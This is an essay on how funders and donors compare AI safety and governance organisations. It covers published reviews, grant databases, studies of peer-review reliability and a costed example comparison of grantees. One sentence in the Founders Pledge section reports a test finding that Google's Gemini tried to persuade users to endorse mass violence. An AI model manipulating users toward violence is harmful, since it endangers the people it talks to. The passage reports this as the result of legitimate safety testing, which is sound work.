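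Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) mostly covered groups that Larks had left out. Longtermist organisations try to improve the distant future, often by preventing catastrophes. For each group, Sempere listed the questions that a numerical estimate of impact would have to answer, then answered them tentatively. The reviews did not give comparable numbers, which would have required Sempere to resolve the remaining uncertainties and convert every group's impact into one unit.

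The format worked best when a group had already published a calculation. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a nuclear war or similar catastrophe, had a model that gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar for its work would do more good than one spent on AI risk. With Sempere's inputs, the figure was about 50%. The format worked worst for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Sempere judged that about five of its researchers worked on valuable things and 14 did not, and was unsure about four. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective", and a donor with other priorities would learn little from it.

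Sempere also reviewed two of his earlier sets of evaluations and found at least five significant mistakes across 34 grants and articles, or about one for every seven items.

In the discussion under Eevee's post, Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave rough numbers of the kind Sempere was looking for. He gave a campaign for a law on advanced AI a 4% chance of success and guessed that the law would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, an expected reduction of 400 in a million. The estimate for a year of research by an average participant in the MATS training programme was about 1.7 in a million, so the campaign was worth about 240 such years. Larsen called both estimates terrible and warned that a badly written law might be five times as harmful as a good one was helpful. At that ratio, a one-in-six chance that the law was badly written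 would reduce the campaign's expected benefit to zero.

### Recent reviews

In 2025 Lydia Nottingham spent about 20 hours over a week investigating whether Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, could play GiveWell's role in AI safety. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* divides more than 50 groups into those working on *guarding* (developing checks that AI must pass before release) and those working on *robustness* (making the AI itself safer). Guarding includes both technical tests and campaigns for regulation, so it combines technical and policy groups, which are usually separated.

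Nottingham then found 13 nonprofits working on robustness against AI far more capable than people. Six were publicly asking for donations, and Nottingham could not rank them. The other seven, including GovAI, were not publicly asking. The main difficulty was adverse selection, because an outsider can't tell whether the large funders turned a group down or never considered it. Nottingham suggested letting experts register anonymous one-click opinions such as "Right idea, wrong team". Donors would learn more from these than from silence, although a group's rivals could also submit them.

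Michael Dickens reviewed more groups, 28 in all, in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. He spent one or two hours on each and stopped as soon as he found a reason not to donate. As a rule of thumb, he avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thinks it has poor judgement on AI policy. He generally did not show the groups his drafts, and later corrected his account of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development. He had missed that it also briefs American policymakers.

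Dickens planned to give $30,000 of his $40,000 that year to PauseAI US, which organises protests for a halt to AI development. The head of another group in the review replied that PauseAI US was probably doing more harm than good, because it could not avoid actions that might badly backfire. The critic competes with PauseAI US for some donations, but also knows its work first-hand.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) discussed only his leading candidates and planned to give PauseAI US another $40,000. He argued that no other American group was running letter-writing campaigns on specific AI bills, and that no grantmaker supported PauseAI US. One reader, who had given away almost $30,000 in the past year, said Dickens's posts had inspired much of it. About 70% went to AI policy groups, though the reader was unsure where the money would otherwise have gone. Dickens does not seem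 to have published a 2026 edition by early December.

Mowshowitz has read applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in three separate years, and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* draws on the last two. It covers many more groups than Dickens's reviews, but Mowshowitz warns that he didn't have time to seriously investigate every promising one. He also leaves out groups he considers a poor use of the next dollar without naming them, so a reader can't tell whether he rejected a missing group or never looked at it. He lists his confidence in one group as medium, but writes below it that he has lowered it to low.

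Mowshowitz (2026) said in *Giving Tuesday* on December 1 that he had not had time to update the guide, and he offered a shorter set of top options instead.

Founders Pledge, unlike these reviewers, has research staff and its own fund. In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), it explains five grants totalling about $1.16 million. The largest, $500,000, went to a team at the research group FAR.AI that tests whether AI models will manipulate people. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is better evidence of impact than most policy groups can offer, because a company changed its product and others can repeat the test. But Founders Pledge did not list the groups it turned down or estimate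 each grant's chance of success, so a donor can't use the account to compare FAR.AI with an alternative.

### Where evaluators disagree

The table compares verdicts on groups that at least two of these evaluators considered. A dash means the source gives no verdict or grant.

| Group | Dickens, 2024 | Mowshowitz's confidence, 2025 | Founders Pledge, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Fifth choice out of 28 | High | – |
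| Lightcone Infrastructure | Would fund with more money | High, and top pick overall | – |
| METR | Might fund with a lot more money | High | – |
| IAPS | Might fund with a lot more money | High | – |
| The Future Society | Would not fund | High | – |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Would not fund | Low | $100,000 |
| FAR.AI | – | Medium | $500,000 |
| Apart Research | – | Low | $200,000 |

Mowshowitz stresses that even low confidence is high praise, since most organisations would not make his list at all.

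The sharpest disagreement is about The Future Society, and it comes largely from different evidence. Dickens looked at the group's publications, thought the proposals in them were mostly empty, and found the word "extinction" only once. Mowshowitz relied on sources he considers credible, who said the group had helped make the EU's AI Act address the most advanced general-purpose models. Both could be right, because a group can publish reports with little substance and still persuade negotiators. Interviews with the negotiators would help show whether Mowshowitz's sources were correct. Even if they were, Dickens would probably rate the group lower than Mowshowitz does, because he doubts that moderate safety rules will prevent extinction.

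Evaluators of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, disagreed partly about whether Britain can influence other countries. Dickens read a few of its reports and objected that recommendations such as building consensus were too vague to act on. Mowshowitz asked someone with experience in the British government, who admired the group's work, but he still lowered his confidence, partly because he doubts that Britain can have much effect elsewhere. Founders Pledge thinks that if Britain's AI safety institutions survive, other countries could copy them, and it paid for polling and press work to defend them. It was also judging only a $100,000 campaign at a particular political moment, while Mowshowitz was assessing a group that he thought could use more than $2 million.

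The verdicts on Apart Research conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different work. Mowshowitz was unsure whether its hackathons, short events at which people build research projects, produce anything useful. Founders Pledge funded a six-month task force testing AI models for manipulation on behalf of the EU's AI Office.

Dickens and Mowshowitz differ over METR and IAPS mainly because they favour different strategies. Dickens wants AI development to stop now, so he sees less value in METR's tests, which could help governments decide when to stop it. Mowshowitz considers METR the gold standard for outside testing. Dickens likes IAPS better than most policy research groups but would rather fund advocacy than research. *Stop donating to AI safety research* also favours political advocacy, arguing that it is much shorter of money than research. Mowshowitz values IAPS for its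 work on chips and its contacts among Republicans.

Dickens used invented numbers to explain his view of Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. In his example, Lightcone makes each of ten kinds of AI safety work 20% better, and each kind is worth 1 point on average, so a donation to Lightcone is worth 2 points. He assumed that well-directed policy work was worth 5 points, so he preferred to fund it directly. A donor who thought policy work was worth 1.5 points would choose Lightcone, even if they agreed with Dickens about what Lightcone had done.

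Evaluations of CSET have had to consider influence that outsiders can't see. In 2021 Sempere read CSET's testimony to Congress and found it thoughtful, but could not tell whether it had affected policy. He asked whether donors should defer to Open Philanthropy, which might have private knowledge. In 2024 Dickens said he would not fund CSET, partly because it had published research on how AI could strengthen the American military. He saw poor public work as a reason to doubt a group's private work too. This inference is reasonable if the same people do both, but less so if a group gives its best advice to officials in private.

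Some disagreements are unlikely to be chance errors. Dickens noticed in 2024 that three of the seven AI policy groups Founders Pledge recommended were the three he liked least. If Founders Pledge had picked seven of the 28 groups he considered at random, the probability of this would have been about 1%. Dickens and Founders Pledge probably used different criteria. He distrusts groups that play down the risk of extinction to look respectable, while others may see the same caution as a sign that officials will listen.

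Agreement between recommendations can also mislead donors. Dickens and Mowshowitz both recommend Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers. But Dickens mentions in its favour that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Mowshowitz advises, thinks Palisade can use more money. A donor who treated these as three independent opinions would be too confident.

### Public databases and grant rounds

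Newer projects try to collect many people's opinions in one place. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes a database where organisations can update their own entries, for instance with how long their money will last, and reviewers publish their top picks with reasons. It is meant to help someone with $500,000 to give quickly find about 15 projects that several trusted people recommend and that still need funding.

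The team tested the site with a $1 million funding round offering grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* names three reviewers: Gavin Leech, who took part in Sempere's valuation exercises; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, who criticised forecasting grants. The team planned to make its decisions by July 28, 2026, so it is too early to know what the grants have achieved. It considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but chose not to for this round, so the scores may not be independent.

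Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone Infrastructure runs, has also completed its first round. It lets donors follow the advice of evaluators with strong track records and share the cost of a project with other donors, without committing money in advance. Manifund's *Trace* database gathers public records of past AI safety grants. Donors can use it to see who has already funded a group, but not whether the money was well spent.

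None of these projects yet investigates the main groups regularly and publishes its verdicts. Manifund considered doing so in 2025. By April 2026 its founder, Austin Chen, could cite one cost-effectiveness analysis, of AI safety YouTubers, and said that nothing similar was planned. Video makers are easier to compare than think tanks because they all produce roughly the same thing.

### Why there is no standing evaluator

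One long-standing explanation for the lack of an evaluator is that the field had too few donors to need one. Ozzie Gooen, the founder of QURI, pointed out in 2023 that nearly all the money came from a handful of funders, while evaluators such as GiveWell mostly serve many smaller donors. Longview's fund for smaller donors, which covers AI and other catastrophic risks, received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, or about $690 each. Even a small evaluation team would cost a large share of the $1.5 million.

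This explanation is much weaker now. *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes a rough estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give away an extra $37 billion a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure, $40 billion. Most of this may go to other causes, but 1% of $37 billion would nearly match Coefficient's AI safety grants for 2025. An evaluator that cost $1 million a year and advised on $50 million of donations would cover its cost if it made those donations 2% more valuable.

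The new money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude's answer was 10%, but said they would have guessed higher themselves. A crash would reduce both an evaluator's own funding and the money its readers can give if its funders and readers held shares in these companies.

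Even with more money available, an evaluator's advice might not change much. A commenter in 2023 thought that at least the top fifth of longtermist groups would get funding anyway. New donors make that more likely for well-known groups, so an evaluator could add more by finding good small ones. However, evaluating small groups costs more relative to the grants they receive. Sempere's valuation exercise cost about $500 per grant, which would be 1% of a $50,000 grant but 10% of a $5,000 one.

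New funding has done less to solve the problem of confidential information. Mowshowitz says he has confirmed from private evidence that the Effective Institutions Project, which tries to influence companies and governments, helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, but he can't publish the details. Founders Pledge's public case for the group, *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, describes workshops, reports and introductions but no such change at a company. A donor who read only the public case would miss what may be the group's best result. Grantmaking.ai can make a group's finances easier to see, but many groups still can't say whom they have advised.

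Public criticism is difficult in a small field. Gooen thought friendships among longtermists had led to a shortage of candid evaluation, and Chen said in the discussion under Trazzi's post that publishing criticism of people in such a close community takes a thick skin. Chen also thought Open Philanthropy and Longview had little reason to publish their analyses, since they would get money whether or not they did, and publishing could only cause them trouble. When the grantmaking.ai team announced its site, it had not decided how to handle negative comments and was considering showing them only to verified funders. This would protect small projects from public embarrassment, but they could not correct mistakes in comments they were unable to see.

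Dickens was giving away his own money, so he could be blunt. He wrote, with only 55% confidence, that the world would probably be better off without the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government and think tanks. Publishing such a verdict after an hour or two of research could reduce donations to a good group.

Capable evaluators are scarce, and offers of money have not always helped. Chen offered to pay Larks for new reports in 2023, and Larsen said he would love to fund a good evaluator. But another commenter, who had taken early steps towards setting one up, said the obstacle had been a lack of interest from funders. Gooen, who has since taken a job at Google DeepMind, observed that people who could do the work mostly preferred jobs at Open Philanthropy or in the field.

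AI tools have made collecting facts cheaper, as FutureSearch's $3 forecasts show, and might have saved Larks some of the painful work. They can't yet replace a trusted person who knows which officials to call. Grantmaking.ai hopes to train more evaluators by letting newcomers build a public record of reviews. It set aside $100,000 of its first round for the best commenters to give away.

Published assessments also go out of date quickly. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and before that at GiveWell, noted that a group with ties to one political party can lose much of its value after an election. GiveWell can rely on studies that took eight years, but an AI policy evaluator might have to revisit its main recommendations every few months. This problem has worsened as AI development has accelerated.

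Evaluators' conflicts of interest may be the hardest problem to solve. Mowshowitz's top pick is Lightcone, and he discloses longstanding relationships with everyone involved and a seat on the board of its former parent organisation. Lightcone now runs a platform that directs other people's donations while raising money for itself. Kidd reviews applications while running a programme that trains many of the field's researchers. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the broader complaint that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Insiders know the field best, and some disclose their ties, but a donor can't tell from a disclosure how much a tie affected the verdict.

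The new donors add another conflict of interest, because some of the groups they might fund want to stop or slow the companies in which these donors own shares. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic employees for its income would have a reason to favour groups that cooperate with Anthropic over those that campaign against it. Funding from donors with no stake in AI would reduce that pressure, but such donors may be hard to find. Chen suspects that even Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who made their fortunes before the current boom, now have much of their wealth dependent on AI.

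## How would a funder run a comparison of several organisations?

In a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, Jason Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders choose between AI governance groups largely by intuition. He had a stake in the argument because he ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. In the first post he asked for donations to keep CAIP from closing within 30 days, and by the seventh and last post it had stopped work. The field's five largest institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, had all turned it down. CAIP had also made hiring mistakes, so the funders' methods may not have been the main reason they rejected it.

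In the last post, on formal grantmaking, he published several of the rejection letters. Open Philanthropy wrote that CAIP's counterfactual impact fell short of its "especially high bar" for advocacy groups, and that it doubted CAIP's political skills. It gave no scores and did not explain how it judged either point. He also read the public biographies of the five funders' AI grantmakers and found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but that person was not on its AI team.

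Green-Lowe had spent five years helping about 30 American counties score applications for homelessness funding. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the totals. He wants AI funders to publish similar criteria, with points and weights, but to be free to overrule the total if they explain why in writing.

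He sent the five funders a copy a week before publishing. Several people sent corrections, but he thought none of them affected his main argument. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) doubted that any well-run fund had formal criteria, and said that the LTFF deliberately employed people with different ideas of what makes a good grant. Another grantmaker warned that if advocates were scored on their meetings with Congress, they would book hundreds of pointless ones. A third had once suggested rating every project in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right.

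The funders had some criteria. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those that averaged above 2.9. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, in *Our grantmaking process*, lists similar factors but will still fund a project whose case for impact is vague. None of these funders told applicants how a strength or weakness would change the result. The letters are good evidence of that, but they don't show that a points system would have led to better grants, or to a grant for CAIP.

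The lack of training may be easier to fix. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Sophie Kim (2026) mentions working on a course in AI safety grantmaking for BlueDot, a training organisation.

### Do scores make judgements more reliable?

A points system can't help much if two qualified people would give the same application very different scores. Most of the evidence on this comes from science funding. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on which applications were good, either in their scores or in their written comments. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, despite having the same instructions.

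This was a hard test because NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, some after a first rejection, so there were few really bad applications for reviewers to agree on. But agreement was also low when 412 scientists scored 48 applications, half of which NIH had not funded.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, with 1 as the maximum. A single review had a reliability (*r*) of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging *k* independent reviews raises it:

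reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If *r* is 0.2, four reviewers give a reliability of 0.5, but it takes 12 to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. The Norwegian funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per application and reached 0.50 to 0.65. Snell resampled reviews from a fellowship competition in *Menage a Quoi?* (2015) and concluded that five reviewers were a practical optimum, because each further reviewer added cost for little gain.

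Clearer criteria would probably reduce disagreement between reviewers only a little. Hesselberg and colleagues found that consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for just 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from how particular people read particular applications. In-depth reviews had about 6% less disagreement than lighter ones, while reviews by hand-picked specialists had about 15% more, perhaps because specialists see more to argue about. So a funder can't assume that AI governance experts will agree just because they all know the field.

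*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports much better results from a European Union research programme, where the experts, usually three per proposal, mostly gave similar scores. But scores can also be similar because reviewers gave nearly every application the same mark. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers' scores were closest together, 0.54 points from the average on a seven-point scale, also had the lowest reliability, because its scores varied so little between applications.

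Reviewers are better at rejecting weak applications than at ranking good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top ones. Part of that gap would arise by chance if most applications fell below the funding cutoff. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* discusses an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which better scores were associated with more citations and patents. When other researchers reanalysed the data, the scores distinguished the top 2% but gave almost no information about the order of grants between 2% and 20%, where NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff.

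### Discussion, lone champions and lotteries

Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but it doesn't necessarily make them right. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, gave the same pool of 25 applications to four panels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 after it, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. The between-panel result is less certain because only 12 applications came up in more than one panel.

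Videos of the meetings show how this can happen. Two panels began with the same average score of 3 for one application, on a scale where lower is better. In one panel, the three reviewers moved to 4, and the chair then remarked that this was still a very favourable score for work with such serious problems. All three promptly changed their scores to 5. The other panel stayed at 3.

Some science funders worry that average scores put bold ideas at a disadvantage, so they let one reviewer overrule the panel with a "golden ticket". Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind this on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. The papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers picked by lottery.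 Citations are a poor measure of policy impact, and conference papers differ from grant proposals, but a funder should at least ask a reviewer who overrules the panel for a reason that others can check.

Averaging reviewers' scores still leaves a lot to luck. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. *Research Funding* argued in 2016 for a modified lottery because scores predicted so little among the better applications. The British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council now award some grants at random among proposals that pass a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this design can let a proposal lose to a clearly worse one if both are above the threshold. Drawing lots only among proposals near the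 funding line reduces the problem.

A lottery suits a funder with hundreds of similar small applications, but it would waste what the reviewers do know about nine established groups, some of which may be ten times as valuable as others.

### What think tank funders ask for

On Think Tanks' *The never-ending impact discussion* (2025) describes two broad types of funder, based on interviews with several funders of one organisation and conversations with other funders and think tank leaders. Funders with a political philosophy mostly base their grants on their confidence in the people involved. They investigate a group before the first grant, then keep in touch through calls and visits, and are glad to see it change a plan that isn't working. One such funder said that "90% of grant-making is relationship building". These funders distrust measures such as article readership. Government agencies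 and more technical foundations want documented outcomes, partly because they have to report to a ministry or board. They ask for evidence that a think tank contributed to a change, and value "stories of change" that help justify the spending.

The interviews were anonymous and the two types are generalisations, but a group with both kinds of donor has to prepare two kinds of evidence. With either kind of donor, the group controls much of what the funder hears, and a charming director may do better on monthly calls than a competent one. The funder should therefore ask every group the same questions and itself choose some of the evidence.

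### What AI tools can do

In *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, Stanford Impact Labs, a funder at Stanford University, explains how it tested AI agents on its first round of applications, of which it gets more than 70 a year. The agents researched each proposal, then compared proposals in more than a thousand pairs. Software ranked the proposals from the results, using a method from chess. This took two days and cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual reviewers.

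The lab also ran the system on more than 200 past applications. It was about as good as the human reviewers at identifying the proposals that the lab had gone on to fund. This test only measured how well the system could predict the lab's choices, so it doesn't show whether those choices were good. The test may also have been too easy, if the agents found announcements of the grants during their background research. The written reports seem more useful than the ranking, since they included points that reviewers had missed about borderline proposals and questions to ask in interviews.

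Most funders are more cautious. DORA, which campaigns for fairer research assessment, brought together more than 40 funders' representatives in March 2026. Most of their organisations ban AI from judging the science in applications, though several use it for administrative tasks such as matching applications to reviewers. Most also forbid reviewers to paste applications into AI systems, to keep them confidential. That concern is stronger in AI governance, where a group's memos may advise a regulator on how to control the company that runs the AI system. A funder can safely use AI to search public records, draft timelines and look for users to interview, if people check the results.

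### Fixing the decision before collecting evidence

This example and its numbers are invented. A foundation has $4 million to give over two years to groups that advise governments on rules for advanced AI. Nine groups qualify, including A and B.

Before contacting the groups, the foundation writes a page stating how much it will give and by when, which groups it is comparing, and what else it could do with the money. It also settles questions that evidence about the groups can't answer, such as how soon it expects the most important decisions about AI to be made. It decides to estimate the value of giving each group another $500,000, so it will use past successes only as evidence of that value.

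The foundation uses a short checklist to exclude groups that can't spend the money well or whose policies it opposes, but it doesn't add up points for the rest. If A scored 85 out of 100 and B scored 60, A would look only 1.4 times as good, though the real difference could be much larger. Adding points also rewards a group for excellent staff and clear writing even if no official ever reads its work. Green-Lowe's scoring system suited homelessness programmes because a county could soon count the apartments. For AI governance, the foundation instead asks its reviewers to estimate each group's impact relative to one of the foundation's past grants.

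### Three best claims and five random items

Each group sends one page on each of its three strongest claims of impact, and names people outside the group who could confirm or deny them. It explains how it would spend another $500,000 and which other donors might provide the money. It also lists everything else it has produced in the past two years, including private briefings, which it can identify by date and type of audience alone. The foundation picks five items from the list at random.

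The comparison needs both the three claims and a random sample. If most of a group's value comes from one or two successes, a random sample will probably miss them, but the three claims alone would show every group at its best. If a group has 40 other items, a random sample of five would contain nothing useful about 2% of the time if half of the 40 had been useful to someone, and 57% of the time if only four had. Five items are therefore enough to expose a group that exaggerates how useful its ordinary work is, but not to measure that usefulness precisely.

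A contractor then talks to people who could have used the work, including some the group did not suggest, and uses process tracing to check any claim that might decide the result.

A's best claim is that an agency took a safety test from its memo. An official with no ties to A confirms this, and thinks the agency would otherwise have taken two more years to adopt such a test. A also says it persuaded a committee to drop a harmful clause, but the committee's staff remember four groups making the same point. An AI company won't comment on the third claim. None of A's five randomly chosen items seems to have affected a decision.

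B's three claims are more modest, and all of them hold up. Users found two of its five randomly chosen items helpful, but would have managed without them.

About nine-tenths of A's estimated value comes from the safety test. If the agency would have adopted one anyway after three months instead of two years, that part would shrink to an eighth of its size, and A's total would fall from ten times the median to about twice (9 ÷ 8 + 1). The contractor should use any remaining time to check how soon the agency would have adopted a test, for instance by asking a second official or looking for earlier drafts of the rule.

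### Scoring alone, then talking

Five reviewers, at least one from outside AI safety, read the evidence and disclose their ties to the groups. If their scores were as reliable as those in the Norwegian reviews, the average of all five would have a reliability of about 0.52 to 0.67. This is moderate at best, but adding seven more reviewers for nine groups would be expensive.

Each reviewer sends in a best guess and a 90% range for every group before seeing anyone else's. They separately state how likely each group is to do harm and how much, since a ratio doesn't show this. The foundation then rescales the answers so that the median group is worth 1 per dollar. It combines them with a geometric mean, which stops one very high guess from dominating.

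| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Reviewer 5 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 40 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The reviewers then meet for half a day and spend most of it on the groups they disagree about. They may change their answers if they can name the fact that changed their minds, and the foundation keeps both the original and revised answers. In this example, nobody learns anything new about A or B, so the figures stay the same.

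The five reviewers could easily be wrong in the same direction, because they all relied on the same official's opinion of what the agency would otherwise have done and all had to guess how long the rule would last. If their errors were independent, the disagreement in the table would imply a range of about 3 to 30 for A. The foundation instead allows for an error of about a factor of ten either way and records A as 1 to 100 and B as 0.1 to 10.

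If we treat these as 90% ranges with independent errors and take the estimates at face value, A has about an 88% chance of being a better use of the next dollar than B, but only an even chance of being at least ten times as good. Both figures matter when the foundation divides its money between them.

### What it costs

| Task | Staff hours for nine groups |
|---|---|
| Defining the decision and preparing the questions | 20 |
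| Collecting claims and drawing samples (4 hours per group) | 36 |
| Checking claims with users and documents (16 hours per group) | 144 |
| Scoring (5 reviewers, 3 hours per group each) | 135 |
| Discussion | 25 |
| Combining the estimates, correcting errors and writing up | 40 |
| Total | 400 |

At $100 an hour, this costs $40,000, and the nine groups' time, at 12 hours each, adds about $11,000. The total is 1.3% of the $4 million, so the comparison is worth doing if it makes the grants at least 1.3% more valuable. This total is also close to the $50,000 that Green-Lowe suggested for hiring an analyst to write criteria and run one grant round.

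These hours are much more valuable if they come from an experienced grantmaker. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people do this work worldwide, and says that much of it is creating new grants instead of judging applications. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new recruit at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $17,000 per working hour. At that rate, taking 400 hours from such a person could delay nearly $7 million of other grants. Coefficient should therefore leave most of the checking to contractors, and might reasonably run the full procedure only for its largest renewals.

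A donor with $500,000 to give could use three reviewers to compare four groups, checking one claim and two randomly chosen items from each. That would take about 70 hours, which at about $100 an hour would cost 1.4% of the money.

### What to publish

The foundation can publish its questions, criteria and timetable before it starts. This helps groups decide whether to apply, and makes it harder for staff to change the criteria to suit a favourite. It can also announce that it will draw a random sample, because a group can't polish five items in advance if it doesn't know which five the foundation will choose. A group could still leave weak work off its list, so the contractor should compare the list with the group's website and ask users what else they received.

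David Kristoffersson has proposed that funders release statistics on how they score applications, or let applicants request some of their own scores. He accepts that this could encourage applicants to game the scoring, but argues it would produce better applications if the criteria are good proxies for value. In the invented case, the foundation sends each group its own results and the reasons for them, without naming the officials who spoke in confidence. It corrects factual errors before deciding.

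Publishing results for named groups is riskier, since a low estimate from one small panel could put other donors off a group. The foundation could get the groups' consent or leave out the names. Either way, it should print the ranges next to the best guesses. If other donors saw only the best guesses of 10 for A and 1 for B, they could think the ranking was clear and miss that, with ranges of 1 to 100 and 0.1 to 10, they might reasonably choose B.

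## How should funding respond to the results?

The foundation in the last example gave A a score per dollar of 10 and B a score of 1. It could give A everything, split the money evenly or choose something in between. The right split depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful to each group and how much the foundation can trust its scores.

### Equal marginal returns

A funder gets the most from a fixed budget when the last dollar given to each group does the same amount of good. If group A's last dollar did twice as much good as group B's, moving a dollar from B to A would do more good overall. The funder should keep moving money until the two are equal. This will usually happen, because A runs out of good people to hire while B cuts its weakest projects first.

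Suppose value grows with the logarithm of funding, so that each doubling of a group's money adds the same amount of good. If A receives *x* dollars and B receives *y*, the total value is

a × ln(x) + b × ln(y)

where *a* and *b* measure how good each group is. The last dollar is then worth a/x at A and b/y at B, and these are equal when the funder divides the money in proportion to *a* and *b*. If A really is ten times as good as B, it should get ten-elevenths of the budget, or 91%.

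A funder using this rule would miss grants that help to start new organisations, which Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving counts among its best. Those grants were "deeply inframarginal", doing far more good per dollar than the weakest grant Coefficient would still make, but nobody could have picked them from a list of existing applicants. Starting organisations takes much more staff time per dollar at first, so Berger accepted that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

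A funder can apply the same rule to its staff's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 hours of work on the split between existing groups would make $4 million of grants 3% more valuable, a gain of $120,000. The same hours spent looking for a founder might have a 10% chance of creating a group that could use $3 million and do three times as much good per dollar as the funder's weakest grants. That gain is worth $600,000 (0.10 × 2 × $3 million). The two uses of time would be equally valuable if the chance of success were 2%.

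Nobody outside Coefficient can tell whether the true chance is nearer 2% or 20%. Berger's main example is MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. Berger's wife now works there. He does not say how many attempts failed. He also warns that funders who start organisations can come to treat grantees as subcontractors for the funder's own plan. Under the marginal rule, a funder supports any proposal that clears the bar, whoever thought of the strategy.

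### How much of A's lead is real?

The highest of nine scores probably owes something to luck, which shrinkage corrects for:

estimate = group mean + r × (score − group mean)

r = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

The foundation should do this in log10 units, where each unit is a factor of ten. A's score of 10 becomes 1, and B's score of 1 becomes 0, which is also the group mean. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of groups are within a factor of 3.2 of a typical one. Suppose also that the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, so that about two-thirds of scores are within a factor of ten of the truth. Then r = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and A's estimate falls from 1 to 0.2. On the original scale, A's lead over B shrinks from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 1.6.

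| Error (log10 units) | r | A's lead after shrinkage | A's share of a budget split with B | Chance that A is really better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 61% | 62% |
| 0.61 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 72% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 76% | 84% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 91% | 100% |

The foundation's own ranges imply an error of 0.61, if they have a 90% chance of containing the truth. An error of 1.0 is more cautious and may be more realistic, since people's ranges are often too narrow, as they were in Sempere's exercise.

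Overreacting to the scores can be much worse than ignoring them. With an error of 1.0, giving A 91% of the money does only as much good as the best split would with 27% less money. The equivalent loss for an even split is only 2.5%. The comparison is still useful, but only if the foundation responds mildly. With an error of 0.5, ignoring the scores becomes the worse mistake, since the even split loses 13% and the 91% split loses 9%.

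Shrinkage also raises the estimates of low-scoring groups. When r is 0.2, a group that scores a tenth of the average is estimated at about 0.63 times the average, so one bad score is a poor reason to drop a group.

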